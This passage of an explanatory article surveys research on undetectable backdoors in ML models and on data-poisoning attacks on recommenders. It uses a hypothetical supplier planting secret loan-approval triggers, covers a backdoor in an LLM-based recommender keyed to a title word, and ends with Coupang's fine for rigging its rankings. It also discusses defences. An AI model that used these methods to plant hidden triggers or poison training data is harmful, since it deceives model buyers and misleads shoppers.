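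Snoogle can go further and make a whole network immune to this kind of training. It puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a final step that takes a majority vote. Changing any one weight can affect only one copy, and the other two outvote it. The training procedure calculates the effect of each weight separately, gets zero every time, and leaves the model unchanged. A bank that tried this training would probably notice, because training that changes nothing is suspicious.

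### Rigging only the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who can read every weight, Goldwasser and colleagues use a method called random Fourier features. The model first turns an application into many features, each of which is the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the fields. Training then decides how much each feature counts:

$$f(x)=\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)$$

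The term $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the weighted sum of the application's fields. The computer randomly draws the weights $g_i$ from a bell curve and the shift $b_i$ from the range 0 to 1 before it processes any of the bank's loan records. Only the $w_i$ come from those records.

Snoogle trains the $w_i$ honestly but rigs the draw of the $g_i$. It picks a secret edit $s$ and arranges for every $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ to land extremely close to a half-integer, such as $3.5$ or $-0.5$. Adding $s$ to an application then moves each cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign:

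$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+s\rangle+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

A feature that contributed 0.8 to the total now contributes $-0.8$. Every feature's contribution changes sign at once, so the total does too, and a refusal becomes an approval. An approval would also become a refusal, so buying the edit only makes sense for applicants who expect to be refused. The edit can be confined to a small share of the fields.

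The bank can examine the training data, the procedure, the finished weights and even the random numbers. To find the backdoor, it would have to tell the rigged $g_i$ from genuine draws, which is closely related to a cryptographic problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Continuous Learning With Errors is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding a short step from one grid point to another is easy in two dimensions but seems infeasible in hundreds, even for quantum computers.

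The proof assumes that at least one of two problems is too hard for quantum computers to solve efficiently: roughly estimating the length of a lattice's shortest step, or finding a full set of short steps in independent directions. The assumption is only that no efficient method works for every lattice, so a fast attack on lattices with some special structure wouldn't by itself refute it.

A variant replaces the cosines with ReLUs, units that output zero for negative sums and leave positive ones unchanged. Snoogle draws the weights so that they vary slightly more along one secret direction than along any other. Shifting an application along that direction raises the average feature above the model's cut-off, so this backdoor can turn rejections into approvals but not the reverse. Detecting the extra variation is a case of sparse PCA. Researchers believe this is infeasible because they believe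 it is infeasible to find a hidden group of mutual acquaintances in a large random network.

Both versions have a commercial drawback for Snoogle. Every customer adds the same secret edit, or a multiple of it, so anyone who has an application from before and after cleaning can subtract one from the other to find the edit and start selling it.

The cosine version has a more serious problem. Without the key, people can efficiently find edits to these models that are stronger than the ones the key provides. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points this out and credits the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The proof of undetectability still holds, but the secret is nearly worthless, because anyone with the weights and enough skill could game the bank's model without Snoogle's help. The signature backdoor doesn't have this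 flaw, because nobody can use it without the signing key.

### Making the supplier prove its work

If Snoogle cheats only by rigging the training, the bank could demand proof that Snoogle trained the model correctly. Cryptographers have methods that let someone who runs a long calculation convince a client that they ran it as agreed, with little work for the client. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss using these methods for training.

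The proof must cover the random numbers, or the cosine backdoor passes every check. The bank could supply the numbers, Snoogle could prove that it drew them fairly, or several independent servers could generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training alone.

The method needs a fixed training procedure that the bank can specify, and this limits its use more than the cost does. It suits a bank that knows exactly what it wants and is only renting computers. If the bank is also paying for Snoogle's expertise, Snoogle chooses the procedure, and a proof that it followed its own instructions gives the bank little assurance. The proof also doesn't show that the loan records are sound. If Snoogle supplies poisoned records, the model will learn the trigger even if the training run is perfectly verified.

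A bank can check a tree-based model more easily, because such models are usually small enough to train on an ordinary computer. If it has the data, the settings and the seed of the random-number generator, it could rerun the training and compare the results. The comparison is clearest if the software gives identical results each time, which the bank would need to arrange beforehand. The bank should pick the seed itself, since a supplier could otherwise try thousands and keep the one whose model suited it best.

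### Hiding the check inside scrambled code

The 2022 work left open whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can be both if honest suppliers also scramble their models.

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is very hard to understand. Kalavasis and colleagues use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that, given two programs of the same size and behaviour, no efficient test can tell which one an obfuscated copy came from. They convert a trained neural network into a circuit of simple logical steps, obfuscate the circuit and convert the result back into a network. A supplier can plant a backdoor during this process, and the bank can't distinguish the resulting model from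 one without a backdoor that went through the same process.

A supplier has legitimate reasons to obfuscate its model. Published weights can reveal its methods and sometimes parts of its training data, and vendors of credit models already withhold formulas from their clients. But Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe this kind of obfuscation as far from practical. A bank can also refuse to buy a model that nobody can read, and the theorem does not protect a supplier that has to hand over an unobfuscated network.

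### Modern image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 tried to apply the ReLU construction to networks that people use in practice. Both worked with image classifiers, where the attacker wants the model to misclassify a picture.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add a backdoor to a finished classifier. The attacker calculates a faint pattern to add to images, then adjusts some weights in the network's last layers to amplify the pattern's signal towards the chosen class. The attacker also adds random noise to those weights to hide the adjustment.

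The experiments covered three kinds of network and three sets of images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than chance, with an average advantage of 0.12, where guessing scores zero.

Choudhary and colleagues prove that finding their backdoor is at least as hard as sparse PCA. However, the proof compares the backdoored network with a clean one that has had the same kind of noise added, rather than with the network as its developer trained it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that training would not naturally produce this noisy network. The proof can be defended on the grounds that the noisy network gives the same answers as the original, so a fair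 detector should not reject it.

That is a reasonable standard for a detector meant to judge whether a network is safe, but a bank can set a stricter one. If honest suppliers don't add noise to their finished weights, the bank could reject any network that shows signs of added noise, whether or not it has a backdoor, and the proof doesn't rule out this approach.

Eggen and colleagues avoid the added noise. Any network that can tell ships from trucks must contain an internal direction that separates the two, and they strengthen that direction instead of planting a random one. They then calculate a change to the image that pushes it along the strengthened direction. They conjecture that the result is undetectable but don't prove it.

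They also ran the modified images through clean networks, which the loan experiments mostly didn't do. Four of their 16 tests show why this is important:

| Network | Intended mistake | Success on clean network | Success on backdoored network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | One type of blood cell taken for another | 19% | 96% |
| Vision Transformer | The same two types of blood cell | 0% | 89% |
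| ResNet-18 | Ship taken for truck | 33% | 93% |
| Vision Transformer | Car taken for truck | 91% | 95% |

Averaged over all 16 tests, the modified images fooled the clean networks 53% of the time and the backdoored ones 93% of the time. An attacker who only modifies the images, without planting a backdoor, can therefore achieve more than half of the 93% success rate, though in the last row the backdoor adds almost nothing.

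Eggen and colleagues describe the loss of ordinary accuracy as minimal. This is fair for most of the Vision Transformers, but one ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%. A bank might well question a model that performed nine points below what the supplier promised.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing power can't find

All the proofs so far assume that the detector has limited computing power. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues removed that assumption for a class of deep networks. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable. The backdoored and honest models come from almost the same probability distribution, so no test can reliably tell them apart, however much computing power it uses.

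The networks must meet three conditions. The first layer must be an untrained random matrix $A$, with entries drawn from a bell curve, that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The later layers must roughly preserve the distances between points. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

The supplier first picks a secret list $z$ of $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. It then draws each row of $A$ at random, but only from those rows whose product with $z$ is almost zero. Adding $z$ to an input therefore has almost no effect on what leaves the first layer:

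$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax$$

The later layers receive nearly the same numbers for $x+z$ as for $x$, so they give nearly the same output. Finding any other pair of inputs that match as closely, without knowing $z$, would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. In one trial with $n=100$ and $m=10$, the secret list shrank to a length of about $1.6\times10^{-10}$ after passing through the matrix. Without the secret, the shortest length that any of three search methods found was 0.03.

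The squared weights of the rigged matrix tend to have a slightly low sum, which leaves a faint statistical trace. A detector that computes this sum gains an advantage of roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, and Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test can do much better. The backdoor is therefore well hidden only if the layer compresses its input severely. In their demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer turned 784 numbers into 256, for which $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57. At that size the theorem gives the attacker only a weak guarantee against detection, and the researchers leave the exact figure for future work.

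This backdoor would also be a poor product for Snoogle to sell, because it gives two different applications almost the same score but doesn't let anyone choose the decision. A refused applicant who adds $z$ to the form gets almost the same score and is refused again. The backdoor might help somebody disguise one application as another. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest an honest use, in which a developer reveals $z$ to prove that it trained the model.

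### How much of this applies to tree-based lending models?

The white-box constructions depend on neural networks with large tables of weights, in which a small planted pattern can look like chance or the result of ordinary training. A tree-based credit model instead consists of questions, such as whether income is below 40,000 dollars, with a score at the end of each path. Training may randomly choose which records and fields each tree uses, but none of these proofs shows how to turn those choices into an undetectable backdoor. The image attacks also differ greatly from an attack on lending, because they spread faint changes over thousands of pixels, while a loan applicant controls only a few fields.

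The signature backdoor, by contrast, works with any model, because the check can run in the software around it. Building the check into the trees themselves would be very hard. Even the simple checksum requires counting odd and even numbers, which trees do badly. A single tree that checked whether a list of 30 numbers contained an even number of odd ones would have to test all 30 and would have more than a billion endpoints. By default, each tree in XGBoost, the tree method used in the loan experiments, applies at most six tests to an input.

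The risk therefore depends largely on what the supplier delivers. If the bank receives a plain list of trees and runs them with its own software, the supplier cannot hide the signature check in the model. The model could still contain one of the cruder triggers from the loan experiments, which are hard to find but have not been proved infeasible to find. If the bank sends applications to the supplier's server and gets back only scores, it has black-box access, and the 2022 proof applies in full to trees as well.

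### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank that can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding noise to the inputs. The bank makes many copies of each application, changes the numbers in each copy by small random amounts, and averages the scores. A signature that Snoogle calculated for one exact set of digits will be wrong in nearly every copy.

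They prove a limit on what a small edit can achieve after this averaging. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ (here a measure of spread, not a signature) and two applications are a distance $r$ apart, then their averaged scores, on a scale from $-1$ to $1$, differ by at most

$$\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,r\approx3.84\,\frac{r}{\sigma}$$

With noise ten times the size of the edit, the score can move by at most about 0.38 for any model, however malicious its maker. But averaging also blurs real differences between applicants, which makes the scores less accurate. This loss of accuracy stays small only if true creditworthiness changes gradually as the inputs change. The bank must also know roughly how large the edits are. A supplier that knows the noise level can plan larger edits, or add spare digits to the signature so that it survives some damage.

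Two years later, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, wrote that adding noise is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which guarantees that similar applications get similar scores but not that the scores are right. A supplier could make the model wrong about every application that resembles a favoured person's. The noisy copies would then all get the same wrong score, so their average would be wrong too. One example in the paper is a tax authority whose model has a secret list of people it never flags for an audit.

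Their alternative is to avoid asking the model about the suspicious case. They compare this with washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any. Suppose a program usually adds correctly, but somebody may have rigged its answer to $37+45$. You can pick a random number, say 12, and ask for $37+12$ and $45-12$ instead. The program returns 49 and 33, and when you ask it to add those, it returns 82. Whoever rigged the original sum couldn't know which other sums you would ask for. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program gets about 15% of sums wrong, scattered at random.

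The same trick works for a loan model if the correct score for one application can be calculated from the correct scores for others. For example, when the true scores are close to a linear function of the fields, the bank can work out an applicant's score from the model's answers on random applications that each look ordinary. The model never receives the applicant's own form, so a signature on that form can't trigger the backdoor.

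Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in 2024 for true answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions. For yes-or-no answers, they produced a clean replacement for the whole model, provided the true answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. Such functions include shallow decision trees and rules that use only a few of the inputs. The methods require no access to the model's weights and no assumptions about the supplier's honesty, and the only untestable assumptions are about the world the model describes.

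It isn't clear that lending meets these conditions. Credit scoring usually uses shallow trees and linear scorecards, which suggests that it might. But the models in the LendingClub experiments classified only about two loans in three correctly, so repayment may not be close to any simple function of what's on the application form. And if repayment were close to linear, the bank could fit a scorecard to its own records and would have little reason to hire Snoogle.

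## Experiments that made recommenders promote a chosen product

Poisoning an online shop's data is easier than poisoning a lender's. A seller only has to open some accounts and click on products, or at worst buy a few, while a ring of borrowers has to take out real loans and repay them. The shop's recommender learns from what customers do, so every account holder contributes a little to its training data. Shoppers also control the label, because a purchase immediately counts as evidence of taste.

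A high place in the recommendations is worth a lot. *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024) cites reports that recommendations bring in most of the revenue and traffic at Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform whose app builds its home page from each customer's past behaviour.

### How a shop works out what goes with what

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering. A shop records who bought, clicked on or rated what in a table with a row for each customer and a column for each product. It can then find customers whose rows resemble yours and suggest what they bought. Or it can compare columns and treat two products as related if many of the same people bought both. Neither method requires information about what the products are or whether they are any good.

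Matrix factorisation does the same job more compactly. It gives each customer $u$ and each product $i$ a short list of numbers, and predicts the customer's interest by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

$$\hat r_{ui}=\mathbf u_u^\top \mathbf v_i$$

Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the recorded purchases. If a group of accounts all buy the same two products, training tends to give those products similar numbers, even if the accounts are fake.

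Researchers have studied the use of fake customer profiles, or "shilling", since the early 2000s. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a shift from simple hand-made profiles to much more sophisticated ones. By 2020 some researchers were training neural networks to generate profiles that resembled real customers'.

### Fifty fake buyers

Suppose 1,000 people have bought a kettle, and 40 of them also bought a descaler, the product most often bought with it. A seller of tea strainers opens 50 accounts and uses each one to buy the kettle and a strainer. The kettle now has 1,050 buyers, of whom 50 (4.8%) bought the strainer and 40 (3.8%) bought the descaler. The strainer moves to the top of the list the shop shows beside the kettle.

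The seller only has to outnumber the 40 people who bought the descaler with their kettle. If the shop has a million customers, the poisoning rate is 0.005%.

A shop that ranked companions by raw share would show its best-sellers beside everything, so real systems usually correct for popularity. This can make the seller's job easier. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, describe a formula from Amazon's published work. If $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the numbers of people who viewed each product and $w_{ij}$ is the number who viewed both, then the similarity of the products is

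$$s_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{\sqrt{w_i w_j}}$$

To apply this to purchases, suppose the descaler has 400 buyers in total and only the fake accounts have bought the strainer. The descaler scores $40/\sqrt{1050\times400}$, or about 0.06, and the strainer scores $50/\sqrt{1050\times50}$, or about 0.22. The seller used more fake accounts than necessary, because five would have been enough to put the strainer first.

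YouTube's published method divided by $w_i w_j$ without the square root, which favours obscure items even more. A video viewed only once, by someone who also watched the popular video, could outrank one that many of the popular video's viewers had watched. YouTube therefore excluded videos below a minimum view count.

Sellers of poor products have a reason to manipulate recommenders. In *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) describe the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack, in which fake clicks tie a low-quality product to a popular one. They designed a detector for the fake clicks and report that it worked quickly and effectively on real e-commerce data.

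### A test on live websites

Yang and his co-authors also tried fake visits on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn for three weeks. They sent the visits from one server and disguised their origin with a VPN that cost about 10 dollars a month. On each site they picked 20 items to promote and 20 to push out of other items' recommendation lists. Their software repeatedly opened a target item's page and another item's page in the same browser session, at random intervals.

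On YouTube, the software made about 2,400 of these paired visits every 12 hours and played each video for about three minutes. By the end, each promoted video appeared in the recommendations beside an average of more than 200 other videos, which together had more than 600,000 views. The changes took one or two days to appear.

The other sites were harder, partly because most of them didn't show how often people had viewed each item, so the researchers had to estimate it. eBay gave much more weight to visits from registered users, and the researchers registered ten fake accounts by hand. On Yelp, where each list has only three entries, a promoted restaurant still appeared in the lists of more than 20 other restaurants. On LinkedIn, a promoted person appeared in about 15 more lists than before.

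Yang and colleagues faked views but not purchases, because buying the products would have cost too much. Their attack on Amazon therefore reached only products with very few recent sales. Amazon showed its "also viewed" list only for those products, and replaced it with a list of joint purchases once sales picked up.

The researchers reported the weakness to the companies, and the sites may have changed a great deal since 2017, but the test shows that a small team with modest equipment could change recommendations on real sites. In a simulation, replacing exact view counts with ranges 2,000 views wide reduced the attack's effect by about 40%, because the attacker could no longer choose as well which items to pair with the target.

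### Using a popular product as a bridge

Promoting a product is harder when the people targeted have shown no interest in anything like it. Researchers generally assumed that this would take fake accounts equal to at least 1% of a platform's users. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to do it with 0.1% or 0.05%.

Their method first looks for a "bridge" product that is easy to promote to the people the attacker wants to reach. The attacker trains a substitute recommender on public data from the same platform, makes one small attempt to promote each candidate product on it, and picks the one whose promotion works best. Fake accounts then buy both the bridge and the target, and an optimisation procedure chooses the rest of their purchases. As the recommender learns to show the bridge to more people, it also shows them the target more often.

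IndirectAD produces a constant skew towards the target. Once the platform has trained on the fake purchases, the target scores higher without anyone adding anything to the input. The bridge, which Mao and his co-authors call a "trigger item", is therefore not a trigger in the backdoor sense.

The experiments covered three recommenders and four datasets: books and art supplies from Amazon, games from Steam, and film ratings from MovieLens. The most striking result was for books. Without an attack, the target book appeared in none of the target readers' top 20 recommendations. With five fake accounts, it appeared for 0.38% of those readers, and with ten, for 1.14%. An older fake-profile attack had no effect with the same number of accounts.

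These effects are small. If the group had about 1,050 readers, which fits the percentages, ten fake accounts reached 12 people and five reached four. Those readers had similar tastes. When Mao and colleagues instead targeted a random third of all users, ten accounts reached 0.40% of them and five reached 0.01%.

IndirectAD's lead over the older attack also varied between sets of runs. In a separate set on the books data with random target users, IndirectAD reached 0.74% and the older attack 0.31%, a lead of only about a factor of two. On MovieLens, the target film already appeared for 5% to 7% of users, and the attack mostly added about one percentage point or less. Some of that gain may be noise, because the figures for the clean recommenders differed by up to 0.6 percentage points between the two sets of MovieLens tests.

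IndirectAD is better evidence that a few accounts can have a measurable effect than that they can make a product sell.

### A word in the product's title

A true backdoor in a recommender would let a seller switch the promotion on. In April 2025, *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* showed how to plant one in a recommender that uses a language model. This kind of recommender reads a prompt listing what a customer has watched or bought, followed by some candidates, and answers with the title of one candidate.

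In an attack called BadRec, the attacker adds a trigger to the titles of a few items and creates fake users who choose those items. The fake users' earlier histories are random or copied from real users, so the trigger is the only thing their choices have in common. The model learns to recommend any item with the trigger in its title, regardless of the customer's preferences.

In the researchers' scenario, an engineer at the shop plants the backdoor and sells the trigger to sellers. A seller could also plant it without inside help, by listing a few products with the trigger in their titles and opening accounts to buy them. Unlike the signatures in Snoogle's loan scheme, a word in a title is public, so a rival who notices that every product with "Ethereal" in its title is suddenly doing well can add the word too.

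The researchers tested BadRec on public datasets of music (LastFM), films (MovieLens) and games (Steam). Fake examples made up 1% of the training data. The triggers they tried were an odd character, the word "Ethereal" and a short poetic sentence. In each test, they added the trigger to one randomly chosen candidate, and the backdoored model recommended that item 95.7% to 100% of the time. Clean models recommended it at most about 7% of the time, so almost all of the effect came from the poisoning.

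A shop monitoring the model's clean accuracy would not have seen a drop. The model's single recommendation matched the user's actual next choice 41% to 48% of the time without the attack and 43% to 52% with it. The published percentages imply that the LastFM and MovieLens tests covered only about 120 and 95 users, so small differences there mean little.

A more important limitation is that the item with the trigger was always among the candidates. A large shop can't list millions of products in one request, so an earlier stage must narrow them down. BadRec's success rate is the chance that the item is chosen once it is on the final list, and an obscure product might rarely reach that list.

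### Scanning titles for triggers

The same researchers propose a defence called P-Scanner, a language model that reads every title, looks for text that doesn't belong, and removes suspicious items from the candidates. Defenders don't know the trigger in advance, so a second language model generates practice triggers and learns to write ones the scanner misses. The researchers trained the scanner on film titles from Netflix, which were not part of the tests.

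| Trigger added to the title | Attack success without the scanner | Attack success with the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| One odd character | 96–100% | 0–0.1% |
| One ordinary word | 98–100% | 15–52% |
| A short sentence | 98–100% | 0–9% |

The scanner works well when the trigger looks out of place and much worse when it could be part of a real title, as "Ethereal" could for an album or a game. An attacker who knew about the scanner would choose a word like that, or perhaps an unusual pair of common words. The tests didn't cover such pairs.

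The scanner also removes some legitimate items. In the tests with the odd character, it lowered the recommender's accuracy by two to nine percentage points. Other defences reduced accuracy more. Rewriting every title with a language model cut the odd character's success rate to between 2% and 10%, but accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points because the rewriting also changed the titles of legitimate items. Rewriting did little against the single-word trigger on MovieLens and Steam, where the attack still succeeded 62% to 86% of the time.

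### One fake account as a switch

Graph-based recommenders link each customer to the products they have bought. Each product's numbers then become a weighted average of its buyers' numbers, each customer's become a weighted average of their products' numbers, and the process repeats a few times. One unusual account can therefore influence products and customers several links away.

*Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*, from June 2025, uses a fake customer account as the trigger. The attacker picks 20 products and a group of customers, and a small neural network designs a fake customer whose numbers will pull the products towards that group. The recommender trains alongside this network, learning to promote the products when the fake customer is present and to keep its recommendations looking normal when the fake customer is absent.

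This is a true trigger, because the same products and customers get different results depending on whether the fake account is connected to the 20 products. But it affects the whole graph, so the promotion reaches the entire target group for as long as the account stays connected.

The researchers tested the attack on data from Gowalla (a location-sharing service), Yelp, Amazon's book section and MovieLens. With the fake account connected, the chosen products appeared in the top ten recommendations of 99% to 100% of the target users and filled 71% to 92% of the places. Before anyone connected it, the products were slightly less visible than in a clean recommender (on Yelp, for example, their exposure was 10.0% instead of 11.8%), so an auditor looking for favoured products at that point would have had no reason to pick these.

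Accuracy fell more than the summary of *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* suggests. The summary reports a loss of about 5%, and the drop in percentage points was smaller than that on every dataset. But the Amazon recommender's share of correct recommendations fell from 20.1% to 17.1%, a relative loss of about 15%.

An ordinary seller also couldn't carry out the attack. A seller can open an account and buy 20 products, but can't set the account's internal numbers or add a goal to the recommender's training. The platform's engineers or an outside supplier that trains the recommender could do this, but they have simpler ways to favour a product. For them, the trigger's main advantage would be that it can stay off during an inspection.

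### A popular product as the trigger

The newest work attacks generative recommenders, which some large video platforms now use. A generative recommender gives each item a short code and writes the code of the next item one symbol at a time, much as a language model writes words. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, October 2026) attacked one using only fake purchase histories. The experiments used three public datasets, two of Amazon product reviews and one of short videos.

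The fake histories all end with a popular item followed by the target. When a real customer's history later ends with that popular item, the model tends to recommend the target next. On the industrial supplies data, at a poisoning rate of 1%, fake histories of random products followed by the target raised its appearances in the top ten by 0.1 percentage points. The increase was 43.3 points when the popular item came just before the target.

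In AlignPoison, the attacker also chooses the products that come before the popular item. The attacker sends short invented histories to the recommender and keeps the ones that already lead it to suggest the popular item, favouring products that often appear in its answers. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the target gained 36.7 points on industrial supplies, 21.5 on office products and 23.2 on short videos, compared with 22.7, 15.0 and 11.3 under the best simpler attack. Choosing the products this way helps most when the attacker has few fake histories. At a rate of 1% on office products, the target gained 33.9 points with chosen products and 33.5 with random ones.

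Zhang and colleagues compare the poisoned and clean models on the same histories, so these gains exclude recommendations the clean model would have made anyway. For one customer who had just looked at a digital caliper, the poisoned model ranked the target, a metal clamp, first, while the clean model didn't include it in its top 50. Accuracy on other histories stayed about the same for the Amazon data and fell slightly for the video data.

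The caliper counts as a trigger because the same customer is recommended the clamp only after looking at the caliper. Since the caliper is a popular product, ordinary customers activate the trigger without any action by the clamp's seller. The promotion therefore runs all day and leaves far more evidence than a secret word would. The fake kettle buyers have much the same effect on a single product page, where the recommender only keeps a count.

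### What a seller would face on a real platform

The experiments with BadRec, IndirectAD, the single-node attack and AlignPoison all used stored datasets. They can show that a product moved up a list, but not that anyone bought it. They also leave out most of a platform's defences against fake accounts.

The first obstacle is the number of fake accounts an attacker needs. On a platform with a million users, a poisoning rate of 1% means 10,000 fake accounts and 0.05% means 500. Mao and colleagues point out that lowering the rate doesn't remove the cost of registering accounts or the risk that the platform will notice automated behaviour. An attacker can use fewer accounts by concentrating on one product's buyers, as in the kettle example, but then reaches only people who look at that product.

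The evidence that fake accounts can escape detection is fairly weak. The tests of IndirectAD and AlignPoison used the same detector, from 2015. When set to flag 1% of real users, it caught at most 1.2% of AlignPoison's fake accounts. Against IndirectAD, it scored 0.22 or less on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. A score this low means the detector consistently rated fake accounts as less suspicious than real ones, so a defender who reversed its ratings would have caught many of them. A simple check for unusual pairs of products scored 0.72 against IndirectAD. When only 30% of the fake accounts bought both the bridge and the target, that score fell to 0.61, but the attack also lost almost half its effect.

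A platform that identifies a few fake accounts can also look for others near them. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, found that the accounts their method generated could form clusters inside a recommender. They also found that the attack worked less well for less popular products, whose sellers presumably need it most. Attackers have responded by making the fake accounts' histories more natural. The attack in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) fills them partly with products that real customers tend to choose alongside the target.

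The attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know. IndirectAD needs data from the same platform or a similar one, and Mao and colleagues expect it to work less well with data from an unrelated platform. AlignPoison needs a recommender that answers requests about invented histories, although 100 requests were nearly enough on the video data. BadRec needs neither, but the seller has to assume that the shop uses a language model that reads titles.

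All of these attacks take effect only after the platform trains on the poisoned data. A platform that retrains often will pick up the fake purchases sooner, but it also gets more chances to delete the fake accounts and train without them. Deleting them may not undo the attack's full effect, because some real customers will have bought the product while it was at the top of the list, and their purchases stay in the data.

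Companies rarely publish data on attacks or on what they detect, because the data could help attackers, according to *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, a Data Skeptic podcast interview with a researcher in the field. Outsiders therefore have little chance of finding out how often these attacks happen, and the lack of public cases of a learned trigger in a shop's recommender is weak evidence that there are none.

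## Coupang and Google: rankings that favoured the platform's own products

A platform's owner writes the ranking formula, so it can promote a product without fake accounts. On 13 June 2024 the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), South Korea's competition regulator, announced that it was fining the online shop Coupang for doing this. The KFTC found that Coupang had pushed at least 64,250 of its own products up its search results between February 2019 and July 2023, and had used employees to write favourable reviews of its own brands. Coupang denies the main allegations and is fighting the fine in court.

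At the time, Coupang had about a third of the South Korean e-commerce market and 31 million monthly users, according to KED Global's *Coupang fined $102 mn for alleged search algorithm manipulation* (2024). Some 210,000 outside vendors sold goods on the site. Coupang competes with them by reselling goods it buys from manufacturers and by selling private brands, which its subsidiary CPLB manages. The promoted products were 58,658 resold goods and 5,592 private-brand goods.

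### How Coupang moved its products up

Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission's Correction Order for Coupang 'Countdown'* describes three algorithms that the KFTC identified. One, Product Promotion, put Coupang's own goods in the top three places. Another, Strategic Good Product, multiplied the ranking scores of private brands and resold fashion items by 1.5. If a vendor's jacket scored 80 and Coupang's scored 60, Coupang's would rise to 90 and overtake it.

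The Cold Start Framework placed up to 15 of Coupang's products per search term at intervals further down the list. Its name refers to a real problem with rankings that learn from sales. A new product has no sales, so the ranking doesn't show it and nobody buys it. Giving new products some exposure is a reasonable solution, but outside vendors also launch new products, and the KFTC found that Coupang's algorithms excluded their goods from the promoted places.

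This was a constant skew, and Coupang was both the planter and the favoured party. The promotion depended on the search term, but the search term wasn't a trigger, because an ordinary search for "bottled water" was enough to make Coupang's brand appear first.

### Employees as reviewers

The KFTC also found that 2,297 employees had written 72,614 reviews of at least 7,342 private-brand products since February 2019, giving an average of 4.8 stars. Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Fined '140 Billion+α' for Manipulating Search Rankings to Promote Own Products* reports that Coupang did not tell shoppers that employees had written the reviews until the KFTC's first inspection in June 2021. Coupang then added a notice, but the KFTC objected that it was at the bottom of the page or several clicks away. Coupang barred outside vendors from reviewing their own goods, calling the practice a serious illegal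 act.

Ten reviews make the most difference to a product that has none. Suppose a shop limits the effect of a few reviews by calculating every product's rating as if it had ten additional reviews averaging 4.0 stars. A new private-brand product starts at 4.0, and ten employee reviews averaging 4.8 raise it to 4.4. A vendor's product with ten honest reviews averaging 4.2 reaches only 4.1.

If the ranking uses these ratings, the private brand appears higher, and the extra sales and reviews raise its score again. After a year, the employees' reviews may be a tiny share of the total, but the product keeps the lead they gave it. Coupang's real formula is secret, so outsiders can't calculate how large this effect was on its site.

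### What evidence did the regulator have?

The KFTC relied heavily on Coupang's internal documents. One described the successful launch of an algorithm that raised products in the search results "according to business strategy" to improve gross profit. Another recorded that total sales of the chosen products had risen by 76% under Product Promotion as of the second quarter of 2019. Meanwhile, Coupang told the public that its default order reflected objective criteria such as sales and users' preferences.

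The documents are good evidence that Coupang promoted its products on purpose and knew the promotion worked. The 76% figure is weaker evidence of harm, because it doesn't show how many of the extra sales would otherwise have gone to outside vendors, or whether shoppers ended up with worse products.

The KFTC's other sales figures are harder to interpret. Coupang's own goods rose from about 60% of sales in 2019 to 70% in 2022, but Coupang was also expanding its range then. Sales of the products that employees reviewed went up while sales of other products fell. The reviews could have caused this difference, but Coupang could also have asked employees to review products it was already advertising or stocking more heavily.

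### From 140 billion to 162.8 billion won

The KFTC calculated the fine from sales related to the violation. The provisional figure of 140 billion won (about 102 million dollars) covered sales up to July 2023. Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission Delivers Decision Document to Coupang* explains that the KFTC then added sales from August 2023 to the end of its review in June 2024. This raised the fine by 22.8 billion won to 162.8 billion. The final amount is about 0.5% of Coupang's 2023 sales, or about a quarter of its operating profit for that year.

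The KFTC also ordered Coupang to stop the practices and referred it and CPLB to prosecutors.

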